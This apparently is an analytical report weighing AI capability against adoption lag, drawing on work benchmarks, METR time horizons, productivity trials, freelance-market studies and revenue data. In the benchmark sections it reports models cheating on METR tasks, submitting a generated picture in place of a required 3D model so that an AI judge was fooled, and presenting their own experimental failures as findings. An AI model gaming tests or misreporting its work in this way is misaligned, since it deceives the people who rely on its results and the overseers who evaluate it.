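A direct test can distinguish between forecasts that employment figures cannot. Suppose a researcher gives AI 240 randomly chosen pieces of exposed work. Given the worked model's capability figures, AI would score about 50 percent under the slow-adoption forecast and about 10 percent under the slow-capability forecast. The standard error would be at most about 3 percentage points, so one test would show which forecast was closer.

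It is hard to build a test from work that is both typical and realistic. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares three tests of office and freelance work. In all three, the AI gets one written brief, works alone and returns one set of files. Employees can ask what a client wants, get comments on a draft and take account of company policy. They also coordinate with colleagues, keep projects going for months and answer for their mistakes, so an AI system could pass all three tests and still be unable to do an employee's job.

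### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks are mostly research and writing, and they take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and judge which is better or call it a tie.

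In the first results, from late 2025, the best models were approaching the experts' level. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of comparisons and tied another 14 percent, for a score of 74 percent. Several generations of models have come out since. The score may also overstate AI's ability, because Brand and Burnham could not tell whether graders judged the work as a paying customer would or by its appearance.

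Newer models are often rated on a variant, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' work. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on the second version, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. But the variant includes no human work, so a high rating is not evidence that a model matches a professional.

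APEX-Agents, a messier test from the company Mercor, also shows fast progress. It covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. The best score was 30 percent in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent on version 1.1. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test.

### How long a task AI can finish

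METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR paid people extra for speed or success and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a logistic curve to their success rates, which fall as tasks get longer. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

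A model with a 16-hour horizon can't be relied on for 16-hour tasks, since it fails half of them. The length of task it can do reliably depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length is halved. The model would then succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take about 3 hours and 95 percent of those that take about half an hour.

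METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the newest models could do almost all of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

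The horizon also applies to a narrow range of work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the original tasks were designed to capture skills for research or software engineering. A 16-hour horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that AI can do 16 hours of an architect's work.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a real job because it uses projects that clients paid for. It contains 240 completed projects collected from freelancers, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600, but a few large projects raise these averages. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, gives medians of about 11.5 hours and $200.

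A project counts as automated only if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, so an almost finished video scores zero. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026.

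That is 38 projects instead of 6. With 240 projects, the newer figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the increase. But part of the increase comes from a better set-up. The first systems had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The later ones had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system that criticised drafts. The early score therefore understated what AI could do, and the models themselves probably improved less than sixfold.

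Grading such work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, it then accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Scores that rest on AI grading alone, such as those from APEX-Agents, therefore deserve some caution, although answers in law or finance are easier to check against a list of facts than a bathroom design is.

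The index is a poor sample of office work. Evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards multimedia, where AI is weaker than with text. Neither the 15.8 percent nor GDPval's 74 percent is a reliable estimate of the share of all exposed work that AI can do.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming offers a cleaner comparison between work that passes a test and work that somebody would use. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests AI on problems from open-source software projects. The maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project, wrote the tasks and set the standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that they spent more than 40 hours on each task. Besides working correctly, a change has to include good tests, stay within the scope of the request and follow the project's style.

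When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported its score on FrontierCode as 29.3 percent. The model scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, an established test that also uses real programming problems. FrontierCode's problems are also harder, so its stricter grading doesn't explain the whole gap.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent. This means its changes failed the maintainers' standard about half the time, on problems chosen to be difficult. The rise from 29.3 percent is only a rough guide to progress because the test had changed.

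### Success over many steps

Whole projects are harder than single tasks partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and AI has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each. If a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the chance of finishing the project is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. Raising the success rate to 99 percent per step more than doubles that chance, to about 82 percent.

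The assumption that steps fail independently is a strong one. If AI fails at 5 percent of steps because it can't do 5 percent of projects at all, and it does the rest perfectly, it will finish 95 percent of projects. Real failures fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

Error correction also raises the chance of finishing. In many jobs, people make mistakes on far more than 1 percent of steps, but they notice most of them and go back. If AI fixes four out of five of its own mistakes, a failure rate of 5 percent per step falls to 1 percent, and the chance of finishing rises from 36 to 82 percent, even though the AI is no better at the steps themselves. If it fixes only half, the chance is about 60 percent. The researchers found that a critic working this way improved the results in the freelance tests. But a critic that can't operate the 3D software will miss the same faults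 as the system that made the 3D model.

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on freelance projects did not fall as projects got longer, even though longer projects should have more steps and therefore fail more often. Models took minutes to finish some work that takes people many hours, such as digital art, but failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. Missing skills seem to matter more in these projects than the build-up of small errors. Accumulated errors are a better explanation in programming, where success does fall with length.

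### Trials with people at work

Randomised trials come closer to measuring what employers would notice, because people use AI in their own jobs. Researchers randomly choose who may use it, or for which tasks, so differences in skill or enthusiasm between users and non-users can't explain the result.

In the best-known trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI was allowed on a random selection of the tasks, and those took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, including the Real-Time Population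 Survey's estimate of 2.1 percent of hours.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger. METR considered the results unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

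Larger trials in companies have found gains that depend on the kind of work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to an AI tool that suggests code raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why the experienced developers in METR's first trial gained nothing.

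*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in general office work with 7,137 employees at 66 firms, a random selection of whom received an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Half a year later, those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work people did.

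These trials remove one part of the deployment lag by giving people the tool. Firms kept their existing procedures, job descriptions and staffing, and the AI was much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The trials measure the early effect of adding AI to existing work, and they would miss most gains from reorganising that work.

### High scores and small gains

Employers care how much human time a task still takes, which can't be read directly from how often AI's work is good enough in a test. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, the GDPval average. Briefing the AI and checking its work takes two hours, and the professional does the task from scratch whenever the result isn't good enough. If AI succeeds 74 percent of the time, the task takes the professional an average of 2 + 0.26 × 7, or about 3.8 hours, which is 45 percent less than before. If such tasks fill a fifth of the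 working week, the professional saves 9 percent of the week.

On whole projects, AI can save little or no time. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes 29 hours. If AI succeeds 15.8 percent of the time, briefing and checking take four hours, and the professional redoes failed projects from scratch, the average time per project is 4 + 0.842 × 29, or 28.4 hours, a saving of 2 percent. If briefing and checking take five hours, using AI takes longer than working without it. Professionals will do better than this if they can repair failed attempts or know which projects not to give to the AI.

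Epoch AI tried this kind of comparison on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graders applied the standards they use for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which would have left a colleague who relied on the report worse off than if they had no report.

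The next models did not pass either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. But Epoch had already removed the task of making basic charts because AI usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing. The chart task is a small example of how AI use can jump once the work is good enough that nobody has to redo it.

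### What the forecasts predict about the gap

The three forecasts differ on how long AI's scores on whole projects will stay far below its scores on single tasks. Under the slow-capability forecast, the gap would last because AI would approach the maximum on well-defined tasks but lack the judgement or consistency to do as well on whole projects, where its success would level off much lower. The fast forecast and the slow-adoption forecast both predict that project scores will follow task scores upwards within a few years. They differ only on how soon firms will then hand projects over to AI, which test scores cannot show.

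Comparing two models on the same tests shows how the gap has been changing.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming problems | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode, changes a maintainer would merge | 13.4% | 29.3% |
| Remote Labor Index, whole freelance projects | 8.3% | 15.8% |

From the first test to the last, the gap widened slightly, from 61 to 64.5 percentage points, even though Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8. The 20-step example shows why the size of the gap is misleading. At 85 percent success per step, AI finishes only 4 percent of projects, so the gap is 81 points. The gap shrinks to 59 points at 95 percent success and 17 points at 99 percent. AI can therefore improve for a long time while the gap stays wide and then close most of it quickly, so the trend in the project score is a better guide to its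 progress.

The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year counts against the slow-capability forecast, because it is hard to reconcile with a lasting barrier, even allowing for the better set-up. The current level doesn't yet count against the forecast, because AI still failed on five projects out of six and its gains could stop at projects that need skills it lacks. There is less reason to expect gains to stop that way in text-based work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI had improved broadly and continuously rather than jumping ahead in a few areas.

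Low scores have also been a poor basis for predicting slow progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher judged January 2026 forecasts of AI's programming ability "much too conservative" only a month after they were made. However, AI has improved fastest in programming, where a computer can check much of the work. If project scores in design, law and administration rise as steeply over the next year or two, it will be hard to argue that AI is little used because it can't do the work.

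## Markets that adopt quickly, and whether slow uptake means weak ability

People who expect a long deployment lag can accept that AI does well on tests and still predict little change in employment. Their critics reply that firms would adopt AI quickly if it could do the work, so slow uptake is a sign that it can't. If the critics are right, employment figures are a much better test of AI capability than the worked model suggested.

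### AI as a new employee

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes this objection, dismissing talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to find a place in the economy immediately. The argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to do the same. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) counts a system as AGI only if it can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and he adds that no such system exists yet.

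Patel argued that AI would be easier to train than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and learn skills from other copies of itself. It would also be less risky to hire, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones but could run as many copies as they liked of a model that had already performed well. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they should adopt capable AI even faster. Because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. Patel put AI developers' revenue "4 orders of magnitude" (a factor of ten thousand) below that level and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as office workers.

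The premise about training is only half right. AI reads faster than any new employee, but much of what an employee learns in the first months is not written down. Patel (2025) spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his business to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips for social media, and rated the results 5 out of 10. By February 2026 he gave AI about 7 out of 10 for choosing clips, but he still paid people to do it because they improved with feedback and the models did not. Deployment lag played hardly any part, since Patel wanted the tools to work and needed nobody's permission. This is only one small business, but a missing ability best explains why he still paid people.

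Larger employers face other delays. They have long-standing rules for giving a new employee access to files, but few have decided what an AI system may read or who is responsible for its mistakes. Skilled immigrants can face delays too. A doctor who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training before practising there, but the delay doesn't mean the doctor can't treat patients.

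Using more copies of a proven model does carry much less risk than hiring more people. But every copy shares the model's flaws, so a mistake that one employee would make once could affect thousands of customers. Employers therefore have good reason to test the first copy for longer than they would interview an applicant. Developers also release new models every few months, so employers have to repeat some of the testing.

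### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the objection in a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei*. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

His main example was Claude Code, which a developer can easily set up alone. Individual developers and young start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review it and security staff have to approve it. Leaders have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Somebody may also have to change access permissions, and an old program that checks code before release may need rewriting, which the model can do but only when a person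 asks.

This comparison is good evidence of a lag because start-ups and large companies can buy the same product. Differences in ability could still explain part of the delay if AI works less well with large companies' older and messier software. But the lag Amodei described is short. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after AI reached the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and doubted it would take as long as five. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. It would reach $1 trillion in two years if it grew tenfold each year, and in a little over four if it grew threefold. On his account, employment figures would be a weak test of AI for a few years, a much shorter period than the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors.

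Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to blame customers' procedures instead of the product. But Anthropic's investment decisions fit what he said. He said the company could not buy enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue in 2027, because doing so would bankrupt it if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. A chief executive who believed that customers immediately buy AI that is able enough would have less reason for such caution, although doubts about the technology would also justify it.

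The two men disagree less than their language suggests. Patel had exempted programming from his claim, and in the interview he accepted that organisations would cause "a slight slowdown". Amodei said that he did not believe AI was basically at AGI, and that everyone in the room would know if it were. So neither thinks that AI could already replace most office workers if firms adopted it. Patel has since become more optimistic about the technology. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026), he expected superintelligence by 2030, but still held that models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do.

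### Safety checks and slow feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor expect longer delays than Amodei does. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on their work, they think each advance in AI has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed, and that each round of deployment will be as slow as it was for other technologies. If so, slow adoption also holds back capability.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations are right to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem first.

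Patel's comparison with hiring assumes that buyers know how capable the AI is. But a hospital that spends a year testing a diagnostic tool is partly finding out whether the tool works. During that year, low use reflects the hospital's uncertainty and would look the same whether the tool was excellent or useless.

Models improved greatly during 2026 while most firms gave them little work, which is evidence against the idea that every advance must wait for wide deployment. Second Thoughts mentions a likely exception for abilities such as programming, which developers can improve in the lab, and progress has been fastest in programming. The case for slow progress is stronger for work whose results take months to judge, such as managing a team.

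Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, that the "normal technology" view holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Even then, he argued, nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### AI that can do most of a job

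Patel's comparison works best for AI that can do an entire job. Suppose a company pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year and AI could do the whole job for $6,000. The company would save $54,000 by replacing one person and changing nothing else. If few companies had done so after two years, that would be strong evidence that the AI was not as good as its makers believed.

Now suppose AI can do only the tasks that fill 70 percent of a bookkeeper's hours. A company with one bookkeeper still needs somebody for the other 30 percent and may well keep the same person at the same salary. Ignoring the time spent checking the AI's work, a company with ten could manage with three and save $420,000 a year in salaries. But it would first have to divide the work differently, retrain the three who stay and decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. A company can hire an immigrant bookkeeper without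 making these changes because it already has a position to fill.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that AI already matches a good employee across office work. It weakens the slow-adoption forecast much less, since the worked model assumed that AI could do half of the exposed work. Such AI could be very valuable and still spread slowly, because firms have to reorganise before they can save much labour.

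Patel has also made a broader claim that does apply to partial ability. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as denying that existing systems would transform the economy even if all AI progress stopped. Patel said large companies were holding back because it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were "too stodgy". The best places to test this claim are markets where buyers can use AI without reorganising anything.

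### Freelance platforms

On a freelance platform, clients buy one piece of work at a time. A client who would rather use a chatbot doesn't post the next job. The client has no employee to dismiss and usually no committee to persuade, so AI that can do the work should reduce demand for freelancers within months.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reviews several studies of freelance markets and reports that generative AI generally reduced demand or earnings in tasks such as writing and translation. The studies differ in what they measured.

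Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job posts on a large platform into 116 skill groups. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills it could replace fell 20 to 50 percent below the level expected from earlier trends. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Meanwhile, demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24 percent, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

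Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 percent. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, which suggests that clients had mostly stopped paying for the simple ones.

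*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed individual freelancers instead of clients' posts and found smaller effects. Freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less.

By contrast, the Danish employees in Humlum and Vestergaard's study had access to the same chatbots, and later to better ones, with no measurable effect on their hours or earnings. The AI's abilities can't explain the difference from the freelance market. Freelance clients could switch to AI more easily, and many of their jobs consist of a single task, whereas an employee does a mixture of tasks that AI can and can't do. For these reasons, abilities that affected freelance work didn't show up in ordinary employment figures.

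The freelance figures may overstate AI's effect on coding work. Technology companies were cutting back in 2022 and 2023, so coding posts might have fallen faster than manual ones even without AI. This is less of a concern for writing and translation. A fall in posts can also understate what AI does, because clients still post the jobs that freelancers use AI to finish faster.

These findings count against Patel's broader claim, because AI that could not replace an employee had already taken over a good deal of paid work. But they support his way of reasoning, since capable AI spread within months where there were few barriers to adoption. Clients who still hire people for complex projects could switch just as easily, and newer models' low scores on whole freelance projects suggest why they haven't. The freelance studies mainly concern the chatbots of 2023. Repeating the comparison with 2026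 data would be an unusually direct test of AI agents.

### Programming

Programmers can also adopt AI quickly. Many choose their own tools, and automatic tests catch some of the mistakes. In the interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that the existing code also helps, because it serves as a written memory. A model can learn from the code in minutes what a new engineer might take months to absorb. Few other occupations keep such a complete record of how they do things.

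Developers' spending rose sharply when the models improved. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grew 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration came from coding agents, which reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the following quarter.

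Procurement departments did not become three times faster that winter, so faster procurement doesn't explain the jump in spending. If better agents caused it, the shortcomings of earlier ones had been holding back much of the spending, as Patel would expect. It is also hard to reconcile with a lag of many years, at least in programming. But it could be a one-time spurt. You and Bye compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024.

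Even rapid adoption may not save much labour. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and says this came true at Anthropic and some other companies. He called it "a very weak criterion" because engineers also set up systems, test features and write design documents. AI could do 90 percent of those tasks too, or even all of today's tasks, before demand for engineers fell by 90 percent. In a February 2026 interview, he estimated that coding models made work about 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from 5 percent six months earlier. Patel had said earlier in the interview that he saw no surge of new software.

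### Inside AI companies

AI developers have fewer reasons to delay adopting AI than almost anyone else. Their employees understand the tools, can try models before release and don't need to negotiate with an outside supplier. Competition also gives them a strong motive to automate. If AI could do most AI research, these companies would probably be the first to use it that way.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's employees already used Claude heavily in February, so the increase is more likely due to better models than to changed habits. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate the division of labour, and their ratings may differ from those the researchers would give.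 Even so, if the company is using Claude almost wherever it can, people led about three quarters of the work mainly because AI couldn't lead it.

Google DeepMind reached an apparently different conclusion. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

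The two reports are compatible because automating part of a process speeds up the whole by less than one might expect (Amdahl's law). Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller because people have to supervise the AI, and experiments have to wait for computing power however quickly somebody writes the code. Normal variation from one model to the next could easily hide such a modest gain.

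Google DeepMind's position, or at least its emphasis, has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but AI's contribution could have grown since the period the October report covered.

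### What revenue can measure

Patel's argument from revenue is appealing because firms can say in a survey that they use AI when they barely do, but are less likely to keep paying for something useless. You and Bye put annualised revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, or about $105 billion together. By the end of November, OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

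These figures are annualized from recent revenue. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) says that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13. For a company growing this fast, the result is far higher than actual sales. Tunguz's *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, a post on an investor's blog, cites Anthropic's filing to go public, which reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That is about $33 billion a year, half the July figure.

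The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. The difference is large. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included partners' sales in full.

None of this matters much for a claim about four orders of magnitude. The table compares revenue with $10 trillion, the low end of Patel's range for knowledge workers' yearly wages, and with $50 trillion, the figure he gave Amodei for all wages.

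| Annualised revenue | $10 trillion in wages is larger by | $50 trillion in wages is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, start of 2026: $30 billion | 330 times | 1,700 times |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026: $105 billion | 95 times | 480 times |
| All generative AI, August 2026: about $200 billion | 50 times | 250 times |

Patel's claim was too strong even in December 2025. Ten thousand times $30 billion is $300 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. By August 2026 the gap was between two and three orders of magnitude for the two companies and about two for the whole market. Patel had also predicted that models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, by which time he expected significant progress on learning from experience. The market had nearly reached that level by August 2026, although he thought the models still lacked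 basic learning abilities.

A hundredfold gap is still large, but we can't tell from it how much is due to missing ability. Revenue as a share of wages is roughly the share of work AI can do, times the fraction of that work people give it, times the price of AI's work relative to the wages for it. With $20 trillion in office wages, revenue would be $100 billion if AI could do half the work, people gave it a tenth of that half, and it cost a tenth as much as people. As with employment figures, weaker AI that people used more heavily could give the same total, and here the price is also unknown.

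Competition can push the price of AI work far below its value. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview that computing capacity costs around $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and that almost anyone can rent it, run a freely available model and make a profit. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt because its models are better, but he thought customers still kept most of the value. If several competitors matched those models, prices and perhaps revenue would fall even though AI could do just as much.

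Customers don't always want the most able model either. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) links to a Financial Times report of the same title. Many buyers evidently found a cheaper model good enough for the work they were ready to hand over. If lack of ability were the only obstacle to using AI, buyers should have been especially keen on the strongest model.

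A shortage of computing power also limits revenue. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that one gigawatt could support about a million AI office workers, which would bring in $100 billion a year at $100,000 each. Ten gigawatts would then support 10 million workers and bring in $1 trillion a year. He thought full AGI would be worth several times more, but that would still mean a few trillion dollars in revenue, not tens of trillions. The two companies' August revenue fell short of the $1 trillion rate by a factor of about ten. Some of their capacity also goes into training new models, which brings in no revenue at first. If computing power became plentiful, developers would probably cut prices to use it all, and revenue could stagnate while AI did more work.

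Wages may be the wrong measure for another reason. In the December 2025 essay, Patel argues that a small number of outstanding people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, while copies of a model are all about equally able. AI that matched the typical office worker would then be worth less than total wages suggest. Revenue can also overstate ability, since firms pay for experiments and agents that fail.

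You and Bye believe revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving now. They also expect that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue when progress stopped would then be less than a third of what those models could eventually earn. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it contradicts Patel's view that a pause would reveal how little existing models can do.

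### Occupations where low use is informative

Low use of AI is stronger evidence that it lacks ability in markets where buyers can switch to it easily. Buyers of short freelance translations, for example, can switch more easily than hospitals can for diagnosis. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose AI can do the work well and cheaply, and the chance that demand for people is still unchanged after two years is 5 percent in translation and 60 percent in diagnosis. If AI can't do the work, suppose the chance is 90 percent in both. Unchanged demand would then be 18 times as likely if AI lacks the ability as if it has it in translation, but only 1.5 times as likely in diagnosis. Someone who started with even odds and saw unchanged demand would end up about 95 percent confident that AI can't do the translation, but only 60 percent confident that it can't do the diagnosis.

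Patel's objection is strongest for freelance writing, translation and illustration, for programming at small companies, and for small businesses whose owners can try a tool immediately. If buyers in these markets keep paying people for work that AI could supposedly do more cheaply, the AI probably isn't good enough, unless the buyers value having a person do it. The objection is weakest in medicine, government and those parts of law and banking where the rules require a person's approval or a mistake could be disastrous.

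Most office jobs, including accounts, customer service and administration at larger companies, fall in between. Legal reviews and access permissions can easily explain why such a company makes little use of a model released last month. They are a much weaker explanation if the company still uses only people for work that models could already do in 2023, unless using AI for that work would mean redesigning the jobs.

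## Which indicators separate which forecasts

Several groups have published AI forecasts with dates, and some of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasters say more about what AI will be able to do than about employment, and several expect employment to look normal long after AI has become very capable.

### The AI 2027 timetable

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. In its scenario, a fictional company automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. For late 2026, it predicts that AI will have started to take jobs but also created new ones, with turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers and a 30 percent rise in the stock market over the year. Ordinary national employment figures in late 2026 therefore don't contradict even this very fast forecast of capability.

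The prediction of "turmoil" for junior engineers looks roughly right, but it was an easy one, partly because "turmoil" is vague enough to fit mixed evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in January 2026 slides, *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20 percent since late 2022. Their data ended in September 2025, so part of the fall had probably happened before the scenario came out. But software developers' share of all US employment rose over the past year, according to the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*.

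In *AI 2027*, later job losses come well after the abilities that cause them, partly because the company developing the AI keeps its best models to itself. An AI that programs better than any human exists by March 2027, but the public doesn't get a cheaper version of it until July. By then, firms have almost stopped hiring new programmers. Before the release, employment data could not reflect the new ability because no customer would have access to it. This delay adds to the time customers take to start using a model after its release.

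Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's timetable in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. They had expected a score of 85 percent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

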